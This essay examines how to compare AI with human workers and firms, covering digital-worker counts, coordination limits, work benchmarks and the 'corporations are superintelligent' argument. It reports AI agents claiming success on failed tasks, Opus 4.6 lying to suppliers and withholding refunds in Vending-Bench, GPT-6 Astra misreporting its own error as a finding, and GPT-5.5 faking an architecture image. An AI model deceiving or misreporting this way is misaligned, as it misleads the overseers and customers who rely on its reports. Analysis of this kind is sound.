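Epoch's estimate only covers tasks that GPT-5 could do, so Epoch did not claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. GPT-5 was much cheaper than a person on those tasks. For example, Epoch estimates that an hour's debugging would cost $50 to $100 if a software engineer did it, and $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

Suppose that AI can do 60% of an accountant's work, and the accountant has to do the other 40% herself. Even if AI does its share instantly, each client still takes her 40% of the time it used to, so she can serve at most 2.5 times as many clients. Adding more AI workers would not raise that limit.

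The most capable models still fall short of employees on some real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's "employee standard". A test at one research organisation is weak evidence about other workplaces, but it is a reason not to count an agent that runs all week as several full-time researchers.

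Epoch replies that the count becomes more meaningful as AI learns to do more tasks. It could then serve at least as a lower bound on AI's economic impact, because AI will also do some things that no human can. The accountant's case supports the first claim. If AI's share of her work rose from 60% to 95%, she could serve up to 20 times as many clients and could use far more AI workers.

The claim about a lower bound is less convincing. Harder tasks may take many more tokens per hour of human work replaced, in which case the same chips would run fewer workers than Epoch's conversion implies. The claim also depends on the last million workers being about as useful as the first.

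### Speed and number

The number of AI copies should be kept separate from their speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. Multiplying these figures gives 50 million workers, but that total doesn't show how many copies there are or how fast each one thinks.

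This conversion works for 50 million separate one-hour jobs, which the million fast copies and 50 million workers at human speed would both finish in an hour. But the steps of the 50-day proof in the previous section have to be done in order. One fast copy could finish the proof in a day, while 50 million workers at human speed would still need 50 days.

Thinking faster helps less when the work involves waiting. Suppose a research task takes eight hours of thinking and a ten-hour experiment. A copy that thinks 50 times faster cuts the thinking to about ten minutes but still has to wait for the experiment. It finishes the task in a little over ten hours instead of 18, so it is less than twice as fast overall.

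AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Dean's forecast, the company uses 6% of its computing power to run the million copies and 35% for experiments. A forecaster who divides all of a company's chips among AI researchers leaves none for their experiments.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Companies often ask several people to check important work, because one person may notice what another has missed. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a bridge design. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the five reviewers are copies of one AI model and always miss the same things, the chance is still 20%. For real copies, the chance would fall in between, since their answers vary to some extent.

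Even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes greatly reduces the value of a large group's judgment. Suppose n equally skilled forecasters each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two of their errors is r. Their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. This can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million copies are no better than ten independent forecasters.

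In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this a severe limitation of current AI. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, so copies of Claude Fable 5 could face the same limitation even if each were as smart as Einstein. He expects that developers could eventually build AI teams with a wider range of thinking than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

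Shared mistakes matter less for routine work that someone can easily check. They even have an advantage, because a developer who finds a mistake can correct it in every copy at once, while a company has to retrain its employees one by one.

### Diminishing returns to extra workers

Even workers with different strengths get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. A simple model of this assumes that output is proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of workers and λ is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of workers doubles output. If λ is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many workers.

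AI research is the case that forecasters discuss most. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Epoch estimates that the frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, so its median of 7 million digital workers would be 700 times as many. The table shows how much faster research would go for different values of λ if each AI worker were as good as a human one.

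| λ | With 100 times the workers | With 700 times the workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times faster | 700 times faster |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 98 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 26 times |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 7 times |

Diminishing returns also make the exact number of workers less important. The top of Epoch's interval is 750 times the bottom, but if λ is 0.5, the larger workforce would produce only about 27 times as much as the smaller one. A better estimate of λ may improve a forecast of research speed more than a better estimate of the number of workers.

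Trammell objects that this kind of formula implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which he finds implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. They could not do it in ten minutes however many of today's engineers they hired, because the engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. If one team could do it in a year, the formula with λ at 0.5 implies that about 2.8 billion teams could do it in ten minutes.

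In Trammell's model, research is limited either by the researchers and their equipment or by the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. AI researchers could be easier to coordinate, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. After that, adding more researchers would help only as fast as people or AI found better ways to coordinate them.

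A shortage of chips for experiments could also impose a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an economic formula in which researchers can only partly make up for a lack of computing power. If the two inputs have equal weight and computing power stays fixed, the formula can be written as

speed = (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

where L is the number of researchers relative to today, and ρ measures how easily they can substitute for computing power. With ρ at −0.2, a hundred times as many researchers make progress six times faster, and 10,000 times as many make it 15 times faster. No number of researchers can make it more than 32 times faster, which is close to the maximum of about 30 that Forethought gives.

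This maximum is very sensitive to ρ. It would be about 1,000 if ρ were −0.1, and less than six if ρ were −0.4. Someone who uses the formula to argue that chips will hold back AI research therefore needs good evidence for a particular value of ρ.

Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided up. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools let more of them contribute. The test would need careful design, because improvements also get harder to find as the training program gets faster, which could be mistaken for the effect of having too many agents.

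## Comparing AI with a firm

A large number of AI workers is not yet a firm. A firm is a group of people who use capital, such as buildings, machines and money, under common direction. It has contracts with suppliers and customers, and it is usually a legal entity that can own property, borrow money and be sued for its debts.

People who call AI "as capable as a firm" normally mean that it can do the work of the firm's staff, and sometimes that it can also direct the firm. Suppose a bakery chain has 400 staff, and 30 of them do bookkeeping, scheduling and advertising. An AI system that did the work of those 30 would match part of the firm's staff. A more capable system might also direct the firm, for example by deciding where to open the next shop. Neither system would own the ovens, hold the leases or have a food licence. Capital, contracts and legal standing stay with whoever owns or operates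 the AI.

Much of what a firm can do depends on what it owns. A mining company with mediocre managers can earn billions if it has good mines, but an AI exactly as good as those managers would earn far less without the mines.

### OpenAI's statement and its five levels

In an OpenAI statement of May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI might conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. AI could do either without the other. For example, a system better than any expert might be so expensive to run that it did very little work. The statement uses the firm as a measure of size, whereas some other writers call corporations superintelligent already and use them as a precedent.

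"Conceivable" is also a weak word, so the statement will not be wrong if nothing of the kind has happened by 2033. It was part of an argument for oversight, including an international authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, and legislators can easily picture a large corporation. The comparison may understate the AI it was meant to describe. If AI beat experts in most fields and its owners could copy it, there is no obvious reason why its output would be limited to that of one company.

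In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of progress towards AGI. The first level is chatbots, and the second is "reasoners", which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. The third is agents that can act for a user over several days, and the fourth is "innovators" that help to invent things. The highest level is AI that can do the work of an organisation.

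The scale does not specify the size or type of organisation. A two-person plumbing business and Toyota are both organisations, and AI may be able to do the plumbers' office work many years before it can do Toyota's. A claim that AI has reached the top level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how big the organisation was and who was still checking the work.

### Patel's fully automated firm

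In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives a much more detailed picture of a company in which AI does all the work and management. He assumes that AI can already do basically anything a person can, so his essay is about what would follow AGI, not when it will arrive. He thinks most people focus too much on how clever a single system will be and overlook what many copies could do together.

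Copying is the simplest advantage. If a company's best engineer is an AI, the company can run a thousand copies of it and pay for the training only once. It can also copy a whole team that has worked well together and assign the copies to many projects at once.

Patel also expects copies to merge what they learn. A human chief executive sees summaries and dashboards, and cannot know what happened in every meeting. In Patel's firm, a central AI would send out specialised copies of itself and later absorb what they had learned, so one copy's conversation with a customer could affect the central AI's next decision. In his example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would replace 30,000 middle managers. He argues that the firm would then follow a single plan, because it would have no employees with aims of their own.

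Finally, these firms could evolve. Successful companies today can open new branches, but they can't produce a second company with the same people, habits and knowledge. The owners of a company made of software could copy all of it, try out variations and keep the ones that earn most.

Patel gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way. One good reason for doubt is that copies are cheap to make but not to run. If a company with a fixed budget splits a project between ten agents, each gets a tenth of the computing power and has to use some of it keeping up with the others. Unless the project is urgent, one agent may be the better choice. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running its central AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was running at close to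 $40 billion a year, or two-fifths of that amount.

Another objection is that the AI employees may not serve the firm's aims. If they are all copies of one model and that model exaggerates its results, every copy will too. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from Zapier, a company that sells office automation, gives some evidence that this happens. When AI agents failed to complete a task across several business programs, they still reported success in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Google's Gemini. A central AI that relied on such reports would be no better informed than a human boss who received misleading ones. Patel himself sees a related problem, which is that shareholders would know almost nothing about the firm while its AI managers would know everything.

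Patel's argument that firms will grow much larger is also incomplete. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who explained firms by the cost of using the market. Finding a supplier and agreeing on a contract takes time and money, so a company does a job itself when that is cheaper. Patel expects AI to make coordination inside a firm so cheap that firms will take on far more work. But AI could also find suppliers, compare offers and draft contracts at very little cost, which would favour small firms that buy in most of what they need. By Coase's reasoning, firms will grow only if AI cuts costs more inside firms than between them. Patel thinks it will, because exact copies of an AI can exchange information without loss.

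He doesn't expect one firm to absorb the whole economy, though. A company's managers learn from profits and losses whether their plans work, and the managers of a company with no competitors and no outside suppliers would lose much of that information.

### Workers, revenue and finished work

To test OpenAI's 2023 comparison, we have to choose a company and a measure. In its last financial year before the statement, Walmart had about 2.1 million staff and sales of $611 billion. Apple had only 164,000 staff but sales of $394 billion.

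If we count workers, AI may already have passed both firms. Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was 7 million AI workers, and even the low end of the range, 400,000, is more than Apple employs.

AI is well short of the largest firms in revenue. Li and Bye project that the leading AI developers' annual revenue will grow fivefold each year to about $1 trillion at the end of 2027, which implies roughly $200 billion at the end of 2026. That is a third of Walmart's sales and half of Apple's, and it is the total for several companies. The figure is also uncertain because estimates of AI developers' revenue usually rely on unaudited run rates, which multiply a recent month's sales by twelve.

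AI does even worse if we count only work it finishes without help. In the best recent result on a set of real freelance projects, AI produced acceptable work on about one project in six. No freelance agency could stay in business with that success rate, because a client who sent it 600 projects would have to check all of them to find the 100 acceptable ones.

A laboratory's revenue does not measure the value of what its AI produces, because the laboratory sells access to a model and the customer decides what to do with it. In Epoch's debugging example, a customer pays $5 for an hour's debugging that would have cost $75 from an engineer, so the laboratory's revenue is a fifteenth of the cost of the human work. If that ratio held for all $200 billion of sales, the AI would be doing $3 trillion worth of work, or about five times Walmart's sales.

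The ratio almost certainly doesn't hold for all sales. Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and for much text they would never have paid a person to write. But a laboratory earns nothing when its own researchers use its models or when the public uses them for free. These errors go in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them well enough to know which is larger.

The AI's contribution can also be hard to measure. Suppose a lawyer pays $3 for a model to review a contract, spends an hour checking the result and bills the client $400. Some of that $400 is due to the AI, but neither the lawyer's accounts nor the laboratory's would show how much.

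Revenue is a crude measure even for comparing ordinary companies. Walmart spends about three-quarters of its sales revenue on the goods it sells. Economists therefore often prefer value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. An AI laboratory that rents its chips would have to subtract the rent, so its value added could be far below its revenue.

### Giving AI a business to run

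A few experimenters have let AI run a very small business. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job.

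Later in 2025 Anthropic tried again with newer models, better tools for tracking costs and a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But staff could still talk it into bad decisions, and it was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead until somebody pointed out that American law bans onion futures. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and human firms also use procedures to get reliable work from people who make mistakes.

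Andon Labs also built a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which researchers can repeat many times. The AI starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But in some runs even the best models misread a delivery date and never recovered. In a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000.

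Opus 4.6 earned some of its money by promising refunds that it never paid and by lying to suppliers. A real shop that did this would lose customers and might end up in court. A simulation that scores only the final balance can therefore overstate how well an AI would run a firm.

### Giving AI the work of employees

In most tests, humans run the firm and AI does some of its tasks. TheAgentCompany, a late-2024 test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, simulates a software company with internal websites and colleagues played by language models. The best agent completed 24% of the test's 175 tasks, and a newer model completed 30% in 2025. When one agent could not find the right colleague on the company's chat program, it gave another user that colleague's name. All of these models are now several generations old.

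OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of over 14 years' experience based the tasks on real work such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. Each task comes with the files the model needs. This makes scoring easier but removes the part of the job in which an employee works out what the task is and finds the information. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expected higher scores to correlate with more useful AI, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could do all the work of a profession.

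They also reviewed the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed from real freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it.

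Other tests use longer assignments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* covers Agents' Last Exam, in which a missing or incorrect part means that the AI fails the whole assignment. In AA-Briefcase, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, models work on multi-week projects and have to piece together the facts from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, most recently in Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

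| Test | What counts as success | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the project | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Every part is present and correct | 26.2% (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | Mid-2026 |
| AA-Briefcase | The work meets every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5) | 2026 |
| Epoch's own work | The work meets the standard for employees | None of six models | November 2026 |

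Scores on the Remote Labor Index have changed fastest. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported the first results in October 2025, when the leading agent, Manus, had completed 2.5% of the projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Fable 5's score is more than six times Manus's. Evaluators could score only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but its score would be 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. Newer models do not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro completed 1.25% of the projects, half of Manus's score.

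Agents' Last Exam shows how much the length of a task affects AI performance. On the hardest tasks, which have many steps and allow no mistakes, Codex passed 8.6%, the average system passed 2.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none.

We can't directly compare newer figures for this test with the 26.2%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), these scores include partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra's score also covers 122 tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2's covers 113. The results show progress, but we can't tell from them how many assignments a client could use as delivered.

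Epoch AI's test is small, but it comes closest to measuring whether AI could do the jobs at one particular organisation. It grew out of Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work in early 2026. AI failed all his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. For the October edition, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

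*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for revision, and the requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing, which could have badly misled anyone who read only its report.

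By October, Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its own work. Dropping the task makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but scores can then stay low while AI takes over more of the job. To track progress towards automating Epoch, we would need to consider the tasks it has dropped as well as the scores on those that remain.

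### From finished tasks to a working firm

Success on individual tasks does not add up to a firm, because a firm's tasks depend on each other. To fill an order, a company may have to read it correctly, check the stock, set a price, book a delivery and send the right invoice. If there are n steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the whole order succeeds is

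P = p^n

With ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, P is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 50 steps it is 8%. To complete a 100-step process nine times out of ten, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If the same 5% of orders went wrong at every step, the company would fill 95% of orders. If no order failed at more than one step, it would fill only 50%. The 60% figure is therefore an illustration, and the true value depends on whether the failures are concentrated in a few orders.

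The AI can check each step and try again if it failed. If it notices every failure and gets one more attempt, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole order succeeds about 98% of the time. Human firms also use checks to catch their employees' mistakes, including second signatures, stock counts and customer complaints.

How much this helps depends mainly on how many failures the checker notices. If the checker notices half of them and never rejects correct work, the whole order succeeds about 77% of the time, even with unlimited retries, because unnoticed failures are never retried. If the AI notices only 16% of its failures, as Zapier's figures for GPT-5.4 suggest, the order succeeds 65% of the time.

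Using a separate AI as the checker does not necessarily solve this. The Remote Labor Index tested AI judges in place of human ones. The Decoder reports that they ranked the models correctly but inflated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model's geometry in the right software, which AI agents are particularly bad at operating. Checking works much better for code, where the AI can run a test and see whether it passes.

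Retrying also doesn't help with a step that the AI can never do, and AI's abilities are very uneven. Suppose an AI does nine steps of a job with 99% reliability each and the tenth with 30%. It completes the job 27% of the time. If developers made it perfect at the nine steps, it would still complete the job only 30% of the time. If a person who is right 95% of the time did the tenth step instead, the success rate would rise from 27% to 87%. A company could be very profitable working this way, but it would still need the person.

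The best models of late 2026 are still much better at some kinds of work than others. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The gaps between particular tasks are bigger than these averages show. In Epoch's own test, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples to work from when it designed a chart in Epoch's style, but it still put in far too much information.

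An AI can also lack skills that people find easy. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a new model, though he reports that most users' reactions were also negative. Difficulty working out what people want would be a serious weakness in a firm, where managers rarely give complete instructions and customers don't always know what they want.

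### Growing a company to $1 billion a year

Steven Byrnes proposes a much harder test in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that AI is not yet AGI because it is nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. He asks us to imagine that humans had the same limitation. We could do parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign us tasks and keep the project on track. In reality, groups of humans have built companies and gone to the moon without such help.

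Unlike the other tests, this one requires the AI to decide what to work on, choose the steps and judge when the work is good enough. For example, it has to notice that customers are leaving, work out whether the price or the product is the cause, and deal with the consequences of its decisions for years.

Read literally, though, the test measures legal standing as well as ability. In most countries a person has to register a company and take responsibility for it, so an AI might fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. The word "intervention" is also unclear. Human founders hire staff, take investors' money and ask lawyers for advice, so it seems fair to let an AI do the same, provided nobody steps in to rescue its plan.

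Very few human founders would pass either, so one AI system's failure is weak evidence about its capability. One success might be weak evidence too. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a developer who paid for 50,000 attempts would expect five billion-dollar companies. A more informative test would give AI systems and human founders the same starting capital and compare how many in each group reached a given revenue. A lower target, such as $1 million within two years, would produce more successes to compare and give results much sooner.

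Byrnes expects that large language models will never pass his test, however much developers improve them, and that a different kind of AI will. His reason is that people don't need a new brain design for each new job. There are 8 billion copies of roughly one design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design can work it out. He thinks language models lack this ability and that developers are making up for it with huge amounts of computing power and research. He doesn't argue for this belief in the essay, and he accepts that he could be wrong.

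Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold within a year, on projects from many fields, which is weak evidence against Byrnes. It is weak because an AI could get better at every kind of freelance project and still need someone to find the clients. An AI that learned an unfamiliar trade while running a business in it, with no extra training from its developer, would be stronger evidence.

In November 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick tried a small version of the test (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, One Useful Thing). He told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would give equipment sales reps early news of parks and water projects that local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments, produced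 the first issues and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices. Mollick's target is a fifty-thousandth of Byrnes's, and meeting it depends on whether sales reps will pay for the newsletter every month.

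## The argument that corporations are already superintelligent

Some writers treat companies as a precedent for AI. Freitas-Groff, for example, used the share of resources that organisations hold as one guide to AI's future share. Others make a broader argument in five steps:

1. Corporations and states do things that no individual can do.
2. They are therefore superintelligent compared with individuals.
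3. People have lived alongside them for centuries, and they have not displaced us.
4. AI will resemble them in the ways that matter.
5. AI will therefore be governable in similar ways, or dangerous in similar ways.

Few writers spell out every step of the argument. They also disagree about the last step, since some find the comparison comforting and others see it as a warning.

### Comfort and warning

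The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) thinks there is very little risk of intelligent robots taking over the world, and notes that we already share it with artificial agents in the form of corporations. He wants society to define the rights and responsibilities of both people and companies, so that companies behave responsibly. Edge's essay *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that machines will become sentient and compete for resources. It calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* makes a similar case for organisations in general, including their computers.

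In a well-known talk at a hackers' conference in December 2017, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross warned that corporations are very old, very slow AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. A company has goals, and it can replace its staff one by one as a body replaces its cells. Whatever it makes, it must bring in revenue or go bust. Stross compared this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. His main example was the car industry, together with the oil companies and road builders that depend on it. He blamed their drive to sell cars for about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

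Stross credited regulators with seat belts and crumple zones, but described two ways regulation fails. Industry insiders may end up running the regulator, because few other people understand the technology. Rules may also arrive too late, as the European Union's rule on cookie notices did in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. He expected the law to cope even worse with AI that changes faster than lawmakers can act.

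Cory Doctorow, another science-fiction writer, wrote on Boing Boing (2017) that he and the writer Ted Chiang also saw corporations as slow AIs. The discussion thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes Chiang's claim that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". Chiang's claim may explain why technology executives fear AI, but their fear could still be correct even if it comes from their experience of business. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He disliked Chiang's essay but agreed that corporations and superintelligent AI could both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore the other things people value. The two could share this trait and still differ enormously in power.

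### Whether corporations are superintelligent

Step 1 is true. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. He accepts that companies are superhuman at work that many people can share, but he puts them somewhere between below-average and very good humans on work that is hard to divide.

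This makes step 2 doubtful, because superintelligence must cover nearly all cognitive tasks. Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, roughly as humans are cleverer than other animals.

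Of these forms, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety. But Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups, so no existing company qualifies. Companies are clearly not speed superintelligences, because none could write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired. They also don't seem to be quality superintelligences. If solving a problem takes an idea that none of the staff can have, hiring more people like them may not help.

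One reader of the AISafety.info article objected that a group of ordinary minds might gain greater depth, or even greater speed, if it were organised cleverly enough. Nobody has ruled this out, but existing companies show little sign of it. Yudkowsky argues that companies are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and that outsiders can often see a better plan than the company's. He also notes that very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. These markets are one of the few known ways to combine many people's judgment into a better forecast. He suspects that managers avoid them because the results are often embarrassing.

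The post on organisations reports a different objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked on AI safety. He thought organisations should not count as intelligences because they are less versatile than people. Yudkowsky's view seems more plausible. He says corporations have general intelligence because their employees do, and a company that meets an unfamiliar problem can ask somebody to work on it.

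### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people. Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that a large group doesn't play much better than its best members.

Each round took two days. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, and four advisers then had 12 hours to write recommendations. The World Team had 18 hours to discuss them and vote, and the organisers spent six hours checking the result. The move with the most votes was played, even without a majority. The advisers were Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Paehtz, who were between 14 and 19 years old. Voters could also use chess programs, argue on a bulletin board and read analysis by a group of Russian grandmasters.

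Krush, who was 15, soon became the team's organiser. She kept a growing record of possible moves and the replies that refuted them, which stopped people from repeating each other's work. On move 10 she found a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and persuaded Paehtz to recommend it too. It won 53% of the vote. From then until move 50, the voters chose Krush's recommendation every time. On move 18 they backed her against all three of the other advisers, and the move turned out well.

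Later computer analysis proved that the game was still a draw after move 50. On move 54 the voters again followed Krush against the other three advisers, but this time her move lost, while both moves the others recommended would have kept the draw. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

A single game shows that 50,000 people with good advice and plenty of time can lose to one person. It can't show how often they would lose, and this one was close. On move 36, Krush's group thought only one move might still save the draw. That move won the vote by 37.7% to 37.1% over one they believed was losing. Conditions were also unusual, because Kasparov read the bulletin board and could follow his opponents' plans, which a company would have kept private. A company could also have removed saboteurs. On move 59, a deliberate blunder won the most votes, and the organisers cancelled the result because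 of ballot stuffing.

The choice of opponent matters too. The World Team was slightly worse than the best player, Kasparov, who said he had never put as much effort into any other game. It was far better than a typical person and would presumably have beaten almost anyone else.

A later game adds a little evidence. Morse (2025), in *Magnus Carlsen held to draw by 143,000 opponents*, reports that a crowd with five coaches drew with Carlsen after 46 days. The crowd cast about 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine of those who signed up voted on a typical move. According to Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025), the organisers shuffled the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, which made memorised openings less useful. Some players wanted to turn down the draw and keep playing for fun, so the crowd didn't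 fully agree on its goal.

Paul lists three more games in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. Carlsen drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat one in 2014. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. Anatoly Karpov also won easily against internet voters in 1996. The crowds lost four of these six games and drew two. The rules varied and the list may be incomplete, but these results don't suggest that crowds are superhuman at chess.

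A company did beat Kasparov in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue won a match against him. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010 and argues that it would play little better than its strongest employee. He is right if the employees have to choose the moves themselves, but given several years, a company can build a machine that plays better than any of them, as Google's DeepMind did for Go by 2016. Many engineers can share the work of building such a machine. The chess votes therefore understate what companies can do over several years.

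### What changes when AI replaces the staff

Step 3 is true only in a narrow sense. Corporations have not replaced humanity, but some have done terrible harm. The Royal African Company, for example, shipped tens of thousands of enslaved people across the Atlantic.

Corporations have also always needed people. A board that decided to kill everyone would need its employees to help, and Yudkowsky points out that even a tobacco company consists entirely of humans who might balk at being turned into paperclips. Humanity's survival alongside corporations is therefore weak evidence that it would survive alongside a system that needs no human staff.

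Employees also prevent smaller crimes, because they can refuse, leak or leave. Suppose a fraud needs the help of 50 employees, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If 50 copies of one AI model do the work and always act alike, either all will report the fraud or none will. The outcome then depends on how the developer trained the model.

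Step 4 is therefore only partly true. The table shows what would happen to the main limits on a company if AI did all the work and management.

| Limit on a company today | With a staff of AI systems |
|---|---|
| Employees can refuse, leak or leave | Mostly disappears, unless developers train the AI to refuse or report |
| Employees think at human speed and need rest | Disappears |
| Employees need pay | Disappears, but the company pays for computing power |
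| Managers fear prison or disgrace | Disappears for AI managers, but remains for human owners |
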